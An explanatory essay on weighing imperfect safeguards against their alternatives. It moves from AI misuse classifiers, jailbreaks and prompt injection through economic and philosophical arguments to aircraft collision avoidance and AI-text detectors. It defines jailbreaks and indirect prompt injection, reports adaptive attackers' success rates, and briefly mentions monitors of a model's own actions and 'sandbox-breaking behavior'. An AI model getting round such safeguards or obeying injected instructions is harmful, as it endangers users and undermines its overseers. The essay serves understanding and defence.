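# Are imperfect AI safeguards better than none? How partial protection is judged, measured and improved

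## What is an imperfect safeguard, and what can it be compared with?

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or reduce a harm. Companies that run AI models add automated safeguards because a model that can find flaws in software or answer advanced questions in biology can help people do damage as well as prevent it. These safeguards miss some harmful requests and block some legitimate ones. An imperfect, or partial, safeguard is one known to fail in some cases, and on present evidence every safeguard on current AI models is imperfect. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of research with advisers from 30 countries, calls today's risk management techniques "all flawed" but adds that combining several can give much stronger protection. People who disagree about when a flawed safeguard is still worth having are often comparing it with different things.

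### One request and the safeguards around it

Suppose someone pastes a web server's code into GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, and asks for an exploit, which is a working program that takes advantage of a flaw in the code. A security engineer might want one to show her employer that the flaw is serious, while a thief could use exactly the same words to request one for a break-in.

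OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity tests built from attempts to get round this training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary users do not write such prompts, so the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse does not show how often the training fails in daily use.

A classifier is an automated system that works alongside the model and sorts inputs or outputs into classes, such as allowed and blocked. It can stop the engineer's request before the model answers, or cut the answer off while the model is still writing it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, covers several designs. A developer can instruct an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful, which is easy to set up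 but slow and expensive at high volume. A model trained specially for the job takes longer to build but costs less to run. A third option is a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer). Probes are fast and cheap to run, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model.

A blocked request doesn't have to end in a refusal. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, block exploit writing, the user gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

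Monitoring a whole account can reveal misuse that no single message shows. OpenAI analyses use both as it happens and afterwards, and it makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk. It can also act against the account. Kumari writes in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that when someone tries to obtain sexual material involving children, OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to law enforcement.

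Access limits restrict who can put the request to the full model. OpenAI at first offered Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. Access limits are imperfect safeguards too, because a thief with a convincing company could apply as well as the engineer's employer.

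Some safeguards fall outside this sequence. Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, but much of that material is also used in medicine or computer security, and removing all of it would make the model far less useful. Astra also has monitors that check the model's own reasoning and actions for unauthorised steps and can halt a task midway. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. OpenAI's round-the-clock team for newly discovered weaknesses is an example.

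### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Any safeguard that sorts requests can go wrong in two ways.

| | The safeguard blocks it | The safeguard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct block | Miss (false negative) |
| **Harmless request** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass |

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that get through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Company figures often match neither rate. When Anthropic launched an earlier version of Fable, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts correct blocks and false alarms together, as a share of all sessions. The average share of sessions with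 a false alarm must therefore also be under 5%, but the figure doesn't measure misses.

Measuring either rate also requires a rule for what counts as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the model, counts a response as safe if OpenAI's policies do not disallow it. A company's rule may not fit the facts of a case. Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points, even though security firms do it for a living. Blocking such a firm is correct under Anthropic's rule but a false alarm given what the firm intended to do with the answer. OpenAI also expects clearer errors, warning that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

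If a safeguard were judged only by how many harmful requests it missed, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score despite being useless. For this reason, the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed its safety index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), to score models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones.

The two errors are linked because most classifiers return a score rather than a yes or no, and the operator chooses the threshold at which blocking begins. Here are ten requests with scores from 0 to 100, all invented.

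| Score | Request | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Explain what a firewall does | Harmless |
| 12 | Find out why my login page fails | Harmless |
| 20 | Summarise a news story about a data theft | Harmless |
| 35 | Explain how a famous computer worm spread | Harmless |
| 41 | Get into a stranger's account, presented as homework | Harmful |
| 58 | Check my own server for known flaws | Harmless |
| 66 | Build a fake bank page to collect passwords | Harmful |
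| 74 | Prove that a flaw in my employer's software is real | Harmless |
| 83 | Write an exploit to break into a hospital's system | Harmful |
| 95 | Write a program that locks a victim's files for ransom | Harmful |

With the threshold at 80, the classifier blocks two of the four harmful requests and raises no false alarms. At 60 it also blocks the fake bank page, leaving one miss, but it raises one false alarm by blocking the engineer's request, which scored 74. At 40 it has no misses but blocks both the engineer and the owner of the server. No threshold removes both kinds of error, because the harmful homework request scores lower than those two harmless ones.

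Moving the threshold therefore reduces one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both takes a better classifier, one that gives the engineer a 30 and the homework request an 80. The child-safety classifier that Kumari describes seems to be this kind of improvement. In early tests, it cut the number of images that people had to review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones. This fits with OpenAI's other figure, that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra also improves on its predecessor in both ways, handling unsafe requests more safely and refusing fewer requests needlessly. Both results come from the company's own tests.

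### Failure by chance and failure by attack

The homework request in the table might score 41 and get through by chance, because the person happened to use wording unlike most of the examples the classifier was trained on. Such misses are scattered and depend on the mix of requests that arrives. An operator can estimate their rate from a sample, as a factory estimates its share of faulty bolts.

Attackers cause misses on purpose. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past an AI model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The person who types a jailbreak wants the harmful answer, but in prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against the user. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" for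 a user who tries to override the developer's instructions. Bengio and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly still, for inputs designed to get around safeguards.

The difference affects how to interpret any percentage attached to a safeguard. If a filter misses one harmful request in ten at random, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak that works, they can reuse it, so the filter's success rate against them falls from 90% towards zero, though it may remain at 90% for everyone else. For models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that sophisticated attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time.

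OpenAI's system card for Astra partly separates the two situations. One test uses a fixed set of hostile prompts. In another, automated attackers adapt their approach to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Both tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI runs in production, so they measure one safeguard on its own. A claim such as "stops 90% of harmful requests" is therefore incomplete without a description of who sent the requests, and the AI Security Institute recommends that developers name the attackers they have in mind when they set a safeguard's requirements.

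### Three comparisons for one filter

A hypothetical filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests sent by a service's actual users. In one week the service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter blocks 900 of those and lets 100 through. It also blocks 2% of the 99,000 harmless requests, or 1,980. Harmful requests may be much rarer than this, which would change the balance of errors considerably. The table compares the filter with some other options, also using invented numbers.

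| Option | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests turned away |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard that never fails | 0 | 0 |
| No safeguard | 1,000 | 0 |
| The 90% filter | 100 | 1,980 |
| A stricter filter | 50 | 5,940 |
| Verified customers only | 10 | 94,000 |

**A safeguard that never fails** is an ideal standard that no available option may meet. Measured against it, the filter falls short by 100 misses and 1,980 false alarms. The comparison draws attention to residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguard is working. One can estimate it by multiplying the number of harmful requests, the miss rate, the chance that an answer leads to harm, and the size of that harm. The 100 misses would leave very little residual risk if the requests were for insulting verses, but may leave more than anyone would accept if they were for help with a weapon. Safety rules often set an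 ideal standard. For example, the AI Security Institute gives a sample requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. If this is read literally, a single successful attack violates it. A real safeguard could meet the requirement if it named the attackers to be stopped.

**No safeguard.** Compared with having no safeguard, the filter stops 900 harmful requests a week but also raises 1,980 false alarms. It prevents at most 900 people from getting harmful help, because the proper baseline includes what they could do with other tools. If 300 of the 900 blocked users get equally good help from a search engine or another model, the filter has kept 600 from getting what they wanted. That number can change as other tools improve, even if the filter stays the same. In late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the best models that anyone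 could download and modify were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A filter matters more when its model can do more than other tools can. Anthropic gave this as its reason for putting safeguards on Fable 5, whose abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could otherwise, it wrote, "be misused to cause serious damage".

A safeguard can be compared with **the best alternative that someone could put in place**. The stricter filter stops 50 more harmful requests but turns away 3,960 more harmless ones, about 79 for each additional harmful request stopped. Serving only verified customers cuts the harmful answers to ten but shuts out nearly everyone. Developers choose among options like these. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.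 Waiting is also an alternative. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections.

The best alternative to a safeguard also changes as safeguards develop. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust. Fewer blocks could also result from a looser threshold, so the comparison depends on that claim, which is Anthropic's own. If the claim is true, the older filter is now worse than the available alternative, even though it blocks the same things as before.

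## Is it a mistake to reject a safeguard because it falls short of the ideal?

A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests looks poor compared with a safeguard that never fails, but good compared with none. In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) argued that comparing an arrangement with perfection cannot settle whether to keep or replace it. He was writing about how a society should pay for inventions, but his reasoning applies to anything that works imperfectly.

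### Demsetz and the nirvana fallacy

Demsetz was replying to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that private firms would invest too little in invention, partly because they could not pass enough of the risk to others. Arrow concluded that the best use of resources would require the government, or another nonprofit body, to finance research. Demsetz granted that markets fall short of the ideal but denied that this made the government a better choice.

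He gave the name "nirvana approach" to the habit of comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal and calling it inefficient because the two differ. He preferred a "comparative institution approach", in which one compares arrangements that could really exist to find which copes best with the problem. Economists now usually call the mistake the nirvana fallacy. In the speech *Alligators in Nirvana*, US Securities and Exchange Commission commissioner Peirce illustrates it with a story from the economist George Stigler. The judge of a competition between two singers hears the first make mistakes and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

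Demsetz thought that the nirvana approach led people into three errors, which Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* quotes at length.

**The grass is always greener.** This is the mistake of assuming that an alternative will do better without having examined it. Demsetz pointed out that studying only the market can't show whether a government would finance research better. Someone makes the same mistake by replacing a filter with human reviewers without asking how many harmful requests the reviewers would miss.

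The **free lunch** mistake is to treat an improvement as if it cost nothing. Arrow had noted that the economy lacked many "commodity options", contracts that pay out only if a particular event occurs and so would let inventors pass on risk. Demsetz replied that if creating a market in these contracts would cost more than people gained from it, its absence would not be a waste. He observed that miners leave some iron ore in the ground because it costs too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that. Similarly, the stricter filter in the earlier example had fewer misses but more false alarms.

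**People could be different.** Insurers leave some risks uncovered because insured people take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Calling insurance inefficient because of these gaps is an error, since it compares the insurance with cover for people more careful than those who exist. Demsetz added that government officials also dislike risk, especially the risk of losing office. A safeguard plan contains the same error if it depends on reviewers reading the thousandth alert of the day as attentively as the first.

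Demsetz's argument is narrower than some of its admirers suggest. In a passage reproduced in Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), he accepted that there might well be a better arrangement than the insurance market and objected only that Arrow had not demonstrated one. This showed that Arrow's conclusion lacked support, but it didn't show that the market was the best option. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further and calls it a market success that some insurance contracts aren't offered. That would be true only if those contracts cost more than they were worth, which Demsetz had supposed but not shown. A company can make the same mistake when defending its filter, by assuming that somebody would have built a better one if it were worth building.

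Demsetz, too, allowed people to use an ideal as a standard, so long as they compared every practical option with it and chose the one that came closest. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the passage in full. For a filter, the standard can be zero misses and zero false alarms. The mistake is to compare only the current filter with that standard and not the alternatives.

### Does ranking two options require an ideal?

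In a lecture called *The Idea of Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2008) criticised political philosophers for concentrating on what a perfectly just society would be like when the practical task is to make existing societies less unjust. In a later book with the same title, he wrote that identifying perfect justice is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing between policies (quoted in Robeyns, 2010, *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*).

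He uses mountains to show why it is unnecessary. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world doesn't help us decide whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley. We have to compare the two. Similarly, we don't need to describe a perfect country to judge that the United States would be more just if its tens of millions of uninsured people had medical insurance, even if all its other problems remained.

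An ideal is also not enough to rank options, because they can fall short of it in different ways. One society may restrict liberty while another distributes wealth unfairly, and a description of the perfect society doesn't show how to weigh one fault against the other. The same problem arises with filters. The stricter filter produces about 79 more false alarms than the 90% filter for each extra miss it prevents, so it is closer to the ideal of no misses and no false alarms only if a miss is more than about 79 times as bad as a false alarm. The ideal doesn't settle whether it is. Demsetz's measuring rod therefore works best where a single unit, such as money, can measure every kind of shortfall.

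Some comparisons don't need such a weighting. A filter with more misses and more false alarms than the 90% filter is worse no matter how the two errors are weighted. Sen argues that a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others undecided, is enough for many real decisions.

Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher who shares Sen's practical aims, agrees that an ideal is not enough but thinks we often need one. She imagines two welfare states, one that has more poor workers and another that has more unemployed people. To decide which is more just, people appeal to principles such as equality of opportunity. This shows that hard comparisons require values, though perhaps not a full picture of a perfect society.

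She next considers people who deny that a problem exists. If citizens believe that their country has already achieved justice between men and women, a critic needs a standard of full justice to show them what is missing. The argument arguably applies to safeguards too, but only against claims that a safeguard is complete. If a company says its filter catches everything, a single miss proves the company wrong, however well or badly other filters perform.

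### Steps that block better ones

In the best-known reply to Sen, the political philosopher John Simmons holds that people should judge a reform partly by whether it leads towards a just society in the long run. Without an ideal to guide them, he argues, they may choose an improvement today that prevents a larger one later.

Robeyns illustrates the problem with numbers. Suppose that perfect justice scores 100 and a society now at 50 can move to either 70 or 55. Moving to 70 is the larger immediate improvement, but the society could then get no further than 80, while from 55 it could later reach 95. Similarly, a hospital that signs a ten-year contract for a mediocre filter gains some protection at once but may lose the chance to install a much better filter two years later.

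The example shows that comparing first steps can mislead. It is less clear that it shows the need for an ideal, because the choice depends on the difference between 80 and 95, not on the figure of 100. The society needs a forecast of where each route leads.

The forecast also has to be fairly reliable. Suppose that the move from 70 to 80 is certain, but the move from 55 to 95 has only probability *p*, and the society otherwise stays at 55. The lower route then averages 55 + 40*p*, which exceeds 80 only if *p* is above 62.5%. The society is also 15 points worse off while it waits at 55 than it would have been at 70, and 15 points better off once it reaches 95 than it would have been at 80. If the second move on either route takes ten years, the lower route needs another ten to make up the loss. A possible better route is therefore a reason to look ahead, but a weak reason to refuse an improvement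 unless someone can say how likely the better route is and how long it will take.

David Wiens, in *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory*, describes a way to look ahead without an ideal, borrowed from engineering. Engineers often start with something that works badly, find out why, and change the design. Wiens counts an arrangement as a failure only if a feasible alternative would be better. Someone dissatisfied with American health care, for instance, could compare it with the systems in Canada and Sweden. The alternative may be one nobody has built yet, though it is then harder to be sure it is feasible. Before adopting a new design, its designers should ask how people might exploit it and whether it would close off later improvements, a question that also applies to the hospital's contract.

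Wiens still sees a use for ideals. Values such as liberty and equality help people judge the options, and the gap between the world and an ideal can make them dissatisfied enough to look for something better. But he denies that principles worked out for ideal conditions can guide the design of real institutions. He discusses a proposal by the philosopher Allen Buchanan that international law should recognise new states only if they respect human rights and are at least minimally democratic. Existing governments would have to agree to this rule, and many of them violate those rights or depend on trade with governments that do. The proposal may be right about justice and still fail as a design, because it takes little account of the people who would have to carry it out.

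### When moving closer to the ideal makes things worse

A step towards an ideal is not always an improvement, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956. Their theorem of the second best concerns cases where the best outcome requires several conditions to hold together. If one of the conditions cannot be met, the best remaining outcome generally involves departing from the others too. Meeting one more of them may help or do harm.

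An invented example with two fuels shows how this can happen. A hundred households heat their homes with gas or coal. A year's gas for one household causes $20 of pollution damage, and a year's coal causes $60. Ideally, the government would tax each fuel for the damage it does. Suppose the coal industry has enough votes to block any tax on coal. A $20 tax on gas alone would meet one of the two conditions, but its effect would depend on what the households that give up gas do instead.

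| | Gas | Coal | Clean electricity | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 70 | 30 | 0 | $3,200 |
| Gas tax, most leavers choose coal | 30 | 60 | 10 | $4,200 |
| Gas tax, most leavers choose electricity | 30 | 40 | 30 | $3,000 |

A household that switches from gas to coal adds $40 of damage, while one that switches to clean electricity removes $20. The tax therefore reduces pollution only if more than two households choose electricity for every one that chooses coal.

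One can also work out the best tax on gas, given that coal stays untaxed. Let *s* be the share of households leaving gas that move to coal, and assume that *s* is the same at every level of tax. When a slightly higher tax drives one more household away from gas, society avoids $20 of gas damage but suffers, on average, $60 × *s* of coal damage. The household also loses something by giving up the fuel it preferred. It was only just willing to pay the tax, so its loss is equal to the tax. The government should stop raising the tax when these gains and losses balance:

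best gas tax = $20 − $60 × *s*

If three-quarters of those who leave gas choose coal, the best tax on gas is minus $25, which is a subsidy. If a quarter choose coal, the best tax is $5. If the government could tax coal as well, the right tax on gas would be $20 in both cases.

*Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens, 2015) argues that many philosophers misread the theorem. It applies when one of the ideal's own conditions stays unmet, not whenever an ideal rests on unrealistic assumptions about the world. If people could eventually meet all the conditions, the ideal might still be a reasonable long-term target. The theorem also doesn't imply that partial steps usually backfire. Some have backfired when researchers measured the results, but you can't predict which will by counting the conditions each step satisfies.

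This limits how Demsetz's measuring rod can be used. An ideal can help people measure results, such as the damage in the last column of the table, but it is unreliable as a checklist of features. Both versions of the gas tax share one more feature with the ideal than no tax does, but one of them leaves the air dirtier than no tax would.

A list of recommended safeguards can mislead in the same way. Suppose that ideally every capable AI model would have a strict filter, but one such model, free for anyone to download, has none. A strict filter on a rival model is then like the tax on gas. Some harmful users will give up when the filter blocks them, but others will switch to the unfiltered model, where no company can monitor their accounts. Harmless users of the rival model will meanwhile face false alarms. Whether the filter is still worthwhile depends on how many users fall into each group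 and on what the rival model could have helped them do without it.

### A dispute over AI safety laws

Arguments about AI legislation often center on the same question. The law professor Peter Salib (2025) defended New York's RAISE Act in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, an essay on the legal website Lawfare. It appeared in June 2025, when the bill had passed the legislature and was waiting for the governor's signature. That version would have required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan for their most powerful models and take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so for between $10 million and $30 million.

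Salib was answering three writers, Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who accepted that catastrophic risks from AI called for targeted rules but opposed the state bills that offered them. As Salib summarises it, Frazier objected to the RAISE Act on four grounds:

- The penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones.
- The attorney general would have limited resources and might use them badly.
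- Terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were vague.
- There might not be enough independent auditors to check compliance.

Ball and Rozenshtein had made similar objections to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that did not become law. All three preferred a single federal regime and supported a ban on state AI laws.

Salib replies that most of these criticisms would apply to any law, since every law has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He adds that the bills did fairly well on the points that worried the critics. The $100 million threshold spared almost all start-ups, companies could choose their own precautions, and private parties could not sue. The sponsors of SB 1047 had also narrowed it to exclude cases where a model only gave out information available elsewhere online, which amounts to measuring harm against a proper baseline.

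His main argument is that the better federal law was not available. The Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation, and the ban on state laws then before Congress would have lasted ten years. Rejecting the RAISE Act would therefore leave the country with no law on catastrophic AI risk.

This is Demsetz's argument applied in defence of regulation, and it works well against the objections about vagueness and budgets. The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem, because without enough of them part of this law might not work. That is a reason to expect less from the law, but a law that works only in part may still be better than none.

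The critics' preference for federal law can also be read as a version of the argument about routes. If each state passes its own rules, companies may face conflicting requirements that are hard to undo. Salib answers that a first law cannot conflict with others, that other states could copy it, and that Congress could still override state laws if conflicts developed. The last answer relies on Congress to act, though he expects it to do nothing about AI safety. Both could be true, since members who would not pass safety rules might happily abolish them, but the critics could fairly ask how long that would take.

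The weakest part of the essay is its case that the law would prevent harm. Salib gives many reasons to think the law would cost little, but few to think it would make a disaster less likely. A published safety plan reduces risk only if it changes what a company does. Developers also make some commitments voluntarily, though they sometimes change them, and the law's effect has to be measured against what those commitments already achieve. By Demsetz's standard, supporters of the law have to examine its likely effects as closely as critics have to examine the federal alternative.

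New York later adopted the RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its adoption confirms that a state law was feasible in 2025, but does not yet show how well the law works.

### Telling a sound objection from a faulty one

The objection that a safeguard can fail applies to every safeguard, and to having none, so it gives no reason to prefer one option to another. A quick check is whether an objection applies just as strongly to what the objector would do instead. Someone who rejects the 90% filter because it misses some harmful requests, and then runs the service without it, has chosen to let all of them through.

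"A better option is available" is a sound objection if it is true. Demsetz's closing remarks, which Farmer Hayek also quotes, suggest what a critic has to establish. Demsetz was willing to recommend abolishing legal monopolies because he thought that governments could do it and that the competition that replaced them would work fairly predictably. A critic of a safeguard should likewise be able to name an alternative that someone can put in place, and give evidence of how it would perform, including its drawbacks. The alternative can be one that will exist soon, provided the critic counts the harm done in the meantime.

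The alternative can be no safeguard at all, if the critic can show that the safeguard does more harm than good. Here is how the test applies to some objections to the 90% filter.

| Objection | Is it sound? |
|---|---|
| It misses 100 harmful requests a week. | Not by itself, because without the filter the service would answer 1,000. |
| A filter with no misses would be better. | Only if someone can supply one at a bearable cost in false alarms. |
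| The stricter filter misses only 50. | Yes, if one miss is worse than about 79 false alarms. |
| Harmful users will switch to another model. | It lowers the filter's benefit. It is decisive only if the remaining benefit is smaller than the cost. |
| The contract will keep out a better filter. | Yes, if the better filter is likely enough and will arrive soon enough. |
| The company claims that it stops everything. | Yes, against the claim. The filter may still be worth having. |

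The test still allows people to reject the best filter on the market. If the requests were for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, 100 misses a week might be intolerable even though no available filter did better. A critic could then point out that the company certainly has the option of not offering the service.

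## When does an imperfect safeguard do more good than harm?

The simplest way to compare a safeguard with having none is to assume that everyone behaves the same either way, although in practice people may grow careless or change their methods. On that assumption:

net benefit = harm prevented − cost of false alarms − running cost

The harm prevented by a filter on an AI model is the number of harmful requests it blocks, times the share whose senders could not have got equally good help elsewhere, times the average harm an answer would have done. False alarms mainly affect users, who lose time or go without an answer. Running the filter also takes computing and staff, and may delay ordinary requests.

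### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so under 1% of its flags are correct.

The flags are so often wrong because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. When the share of harmful requests (the base rate) is this low, catching more of them barely makes the flags more accurate. Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, about 99% of its flags would still be wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help more, but only about 8% of flags would then be right.

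Whether such a filter is worth having depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose it costs $1,000 to run, and a third of the 90 people it blocks could get equally good help elsewhere, so it stops only 60. The table shows how much harm an answer would have to cause, on average, for the filter to break even. The costs are invented.

| What follows a flag | Cost of one false alarm | Cost of all false alarms | Break-even harm per answer |
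|---|---|---|---|
| A brief block | $0.50 | $5,000 | $100 |
| A day's suspension | $20 | $200,000 | $3,350 |
| An accusation of a crime | $2,000 | $20 million | $333,000 |

A harmful answer with a one in 10,000 chance of leading to $1 million of damage would justify the brief block but fall far short of justifying the accusation.

Besides the expense, accusing people on this basis would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Blocking a request doesn't accuse the person who typed it, and an innocent user can reword it or give up. An operator can block at the first flag and look for more evidence before accusing anyone, but that evidence has to be good. If a second, independent check confirmed 90% of the correct catches and cleared 99% of the false alarms, 81 guilty people and about 100 innocent ones would still be flagged.

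### Collision avoidance in aircraft

The formula leaves out the possibility that a safeguard will cause the harm it was built to prevent. Aviation engineers have measured this for decades in the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. The system exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, estimates how soon each will be at its closest, and if necessary instructs the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate their instructions. About 30,000 aircraft worldwide carry the system, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024).

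False alarms delayed the adoption of collision avoidance systems in aircraft. Several manufacturers built such systems in the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to a booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The systems worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would produce so many unnecessary alarms around busy airports that crews would stop trusting them. TCAS, a later collision avoidance system, entered full-time airline service in 1990, and subsequent versions continued to reduce nuisance alerts.

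Engineers judge TCAS by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with TCAS ÷ probability without TCAS

A ratio of 100% would mean that TCAS made no difference, and anything higher would mean that it made flying more dangerous. To calculate the ratio, engineers simulate the same encounter with and without the system. Chludzinski (1999) counted a near-collision whenever two simulated aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other vertically at their closest point. Comparing the two simulations separates unresolved near-collisions, which happen with or without TCAS, from induced ones, which happen only with it. The risk ratio is the total number of both kinds divided by the number of near-collisions that would happen without TCAS.

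*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) simulated 500,000 encounters modelled on US radar data. Here are its results for version 7.0, converted into near-collisions per million encounters between two aircraft with TCAS.

| | Without TCAS | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow TCAS | 3,100 | 40 | 10 | 1.61% |
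| One crew ignores it | 3,100 | 166 | 139 | 9.85% |

TCAS fails the ideal standard that a safety device should never endanger anyone. Compared with having no TCAS, though, it cuts near-collisions by more than 98% when both crews follow it, and by about 90% when only one does. The people in the ten near-collisions it induced may not be the ones it would have saved elsewhere, so a favourable total doesn't mean everyone benefits.

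The ratio also depends on the traffic. In an earlier simulation based on European data, the ratio was 23.1% when one crew ignored TCAS. Aircraft in that simulation were more often climbing or descending, which makes their paths harder to predict.

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew had followed the air traffic controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS, and the FAA lists this as a contributing factor. TCAS also had a design weakness. It can reverse an instruction, for example from climb to descend, if the danger grows, but Espindle and colleagues write that it failed to do so at Überlingen, and that a reversal might have led the pilots to avoid the accident. The same problem had probably contributed to a near-collision over Japan the year before.

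Aviation authorities kept TCAS and changed it. Version 7.1, whose standard they approved in 2008, allows reversals in more situations. It also replaces the spoken instruction "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" with "Level Off, Level Off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster instead of more slowly.

The improvement in the US simulation was small. The risk ratio fell from 1.61% to 1.59% when both crews followed TCAS, and from 9.85% to 9.61% when one did not. With both crews following it, upgrading would prevent about 12 near-collisions per billion flight hours and cause fewer than one. That is a strong case for upgrading, even though the new version is almost as imperfect as the old one.

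### Detectors of AI-written text

OpenAI released a free detector for AI-written text in January 2023, partly to learn "whether imperfect tools like this one are useful". OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the detector caught 26% of AI-written passages in a deliberately difficult test and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by people. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

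If those rates held for 1,000 student essays, 200 of them written by AI, the detector would flag 52 of the AI essays and 72 of the others. Most flags would be right only if AI had written more than a quarter of the essays. OpenAI had told users not to treat the detector as their main evidence, but an accused student would still have had trouble answering the accusation. As Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* points out, a plagiarism checker can show the text a student copied, but an AI detector has no source to show.

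Some newer detectors raise far fewer false alarms. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that open-source detectors mislabelled up to 78% of human writing as AI-generated, while the commercial detector Pangram almost never flagged human writing or missed AI writing. They suggest that an institution first decide what false alarm rate it can tolerate, then compare detectors at that rate. When they set the limit at 0.5%, only Pangram could meet it without losing accuracy.

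Newer AI models have since made detection harder. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 written by people. Its miss rate on abstracts rewritten by AI varied greatly by model, and it classified about four in five of those rewritten by Muse Glimmer as fully human.

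A detector with that many misses can still provide good evidence when it flags something. Suppose Muse Glimmer has rewritten 200 of 1,000 abstracts. Pangram would flag about 40 of them and, on average, fewer than one of the other 800. Most of the rewritten abstracts would get through, but nearly every flag would be right. A flag would be far better evidence for an accusation than one from OpenAI's detector, but this depends on AI text being common. With only 100 targets in a million, even Pangram's false alarm rate of 0.02% would produce 200 false alarms.

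The false alarm rate also depends on how people read the labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT's release, and both rarely labelled them as AI-written. GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results. An admissions office that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating therefore loses much of the detector's accuracy.

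Detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written. Whether an editor accuses some of those writers of using AI might depend on which detector the editor uses.

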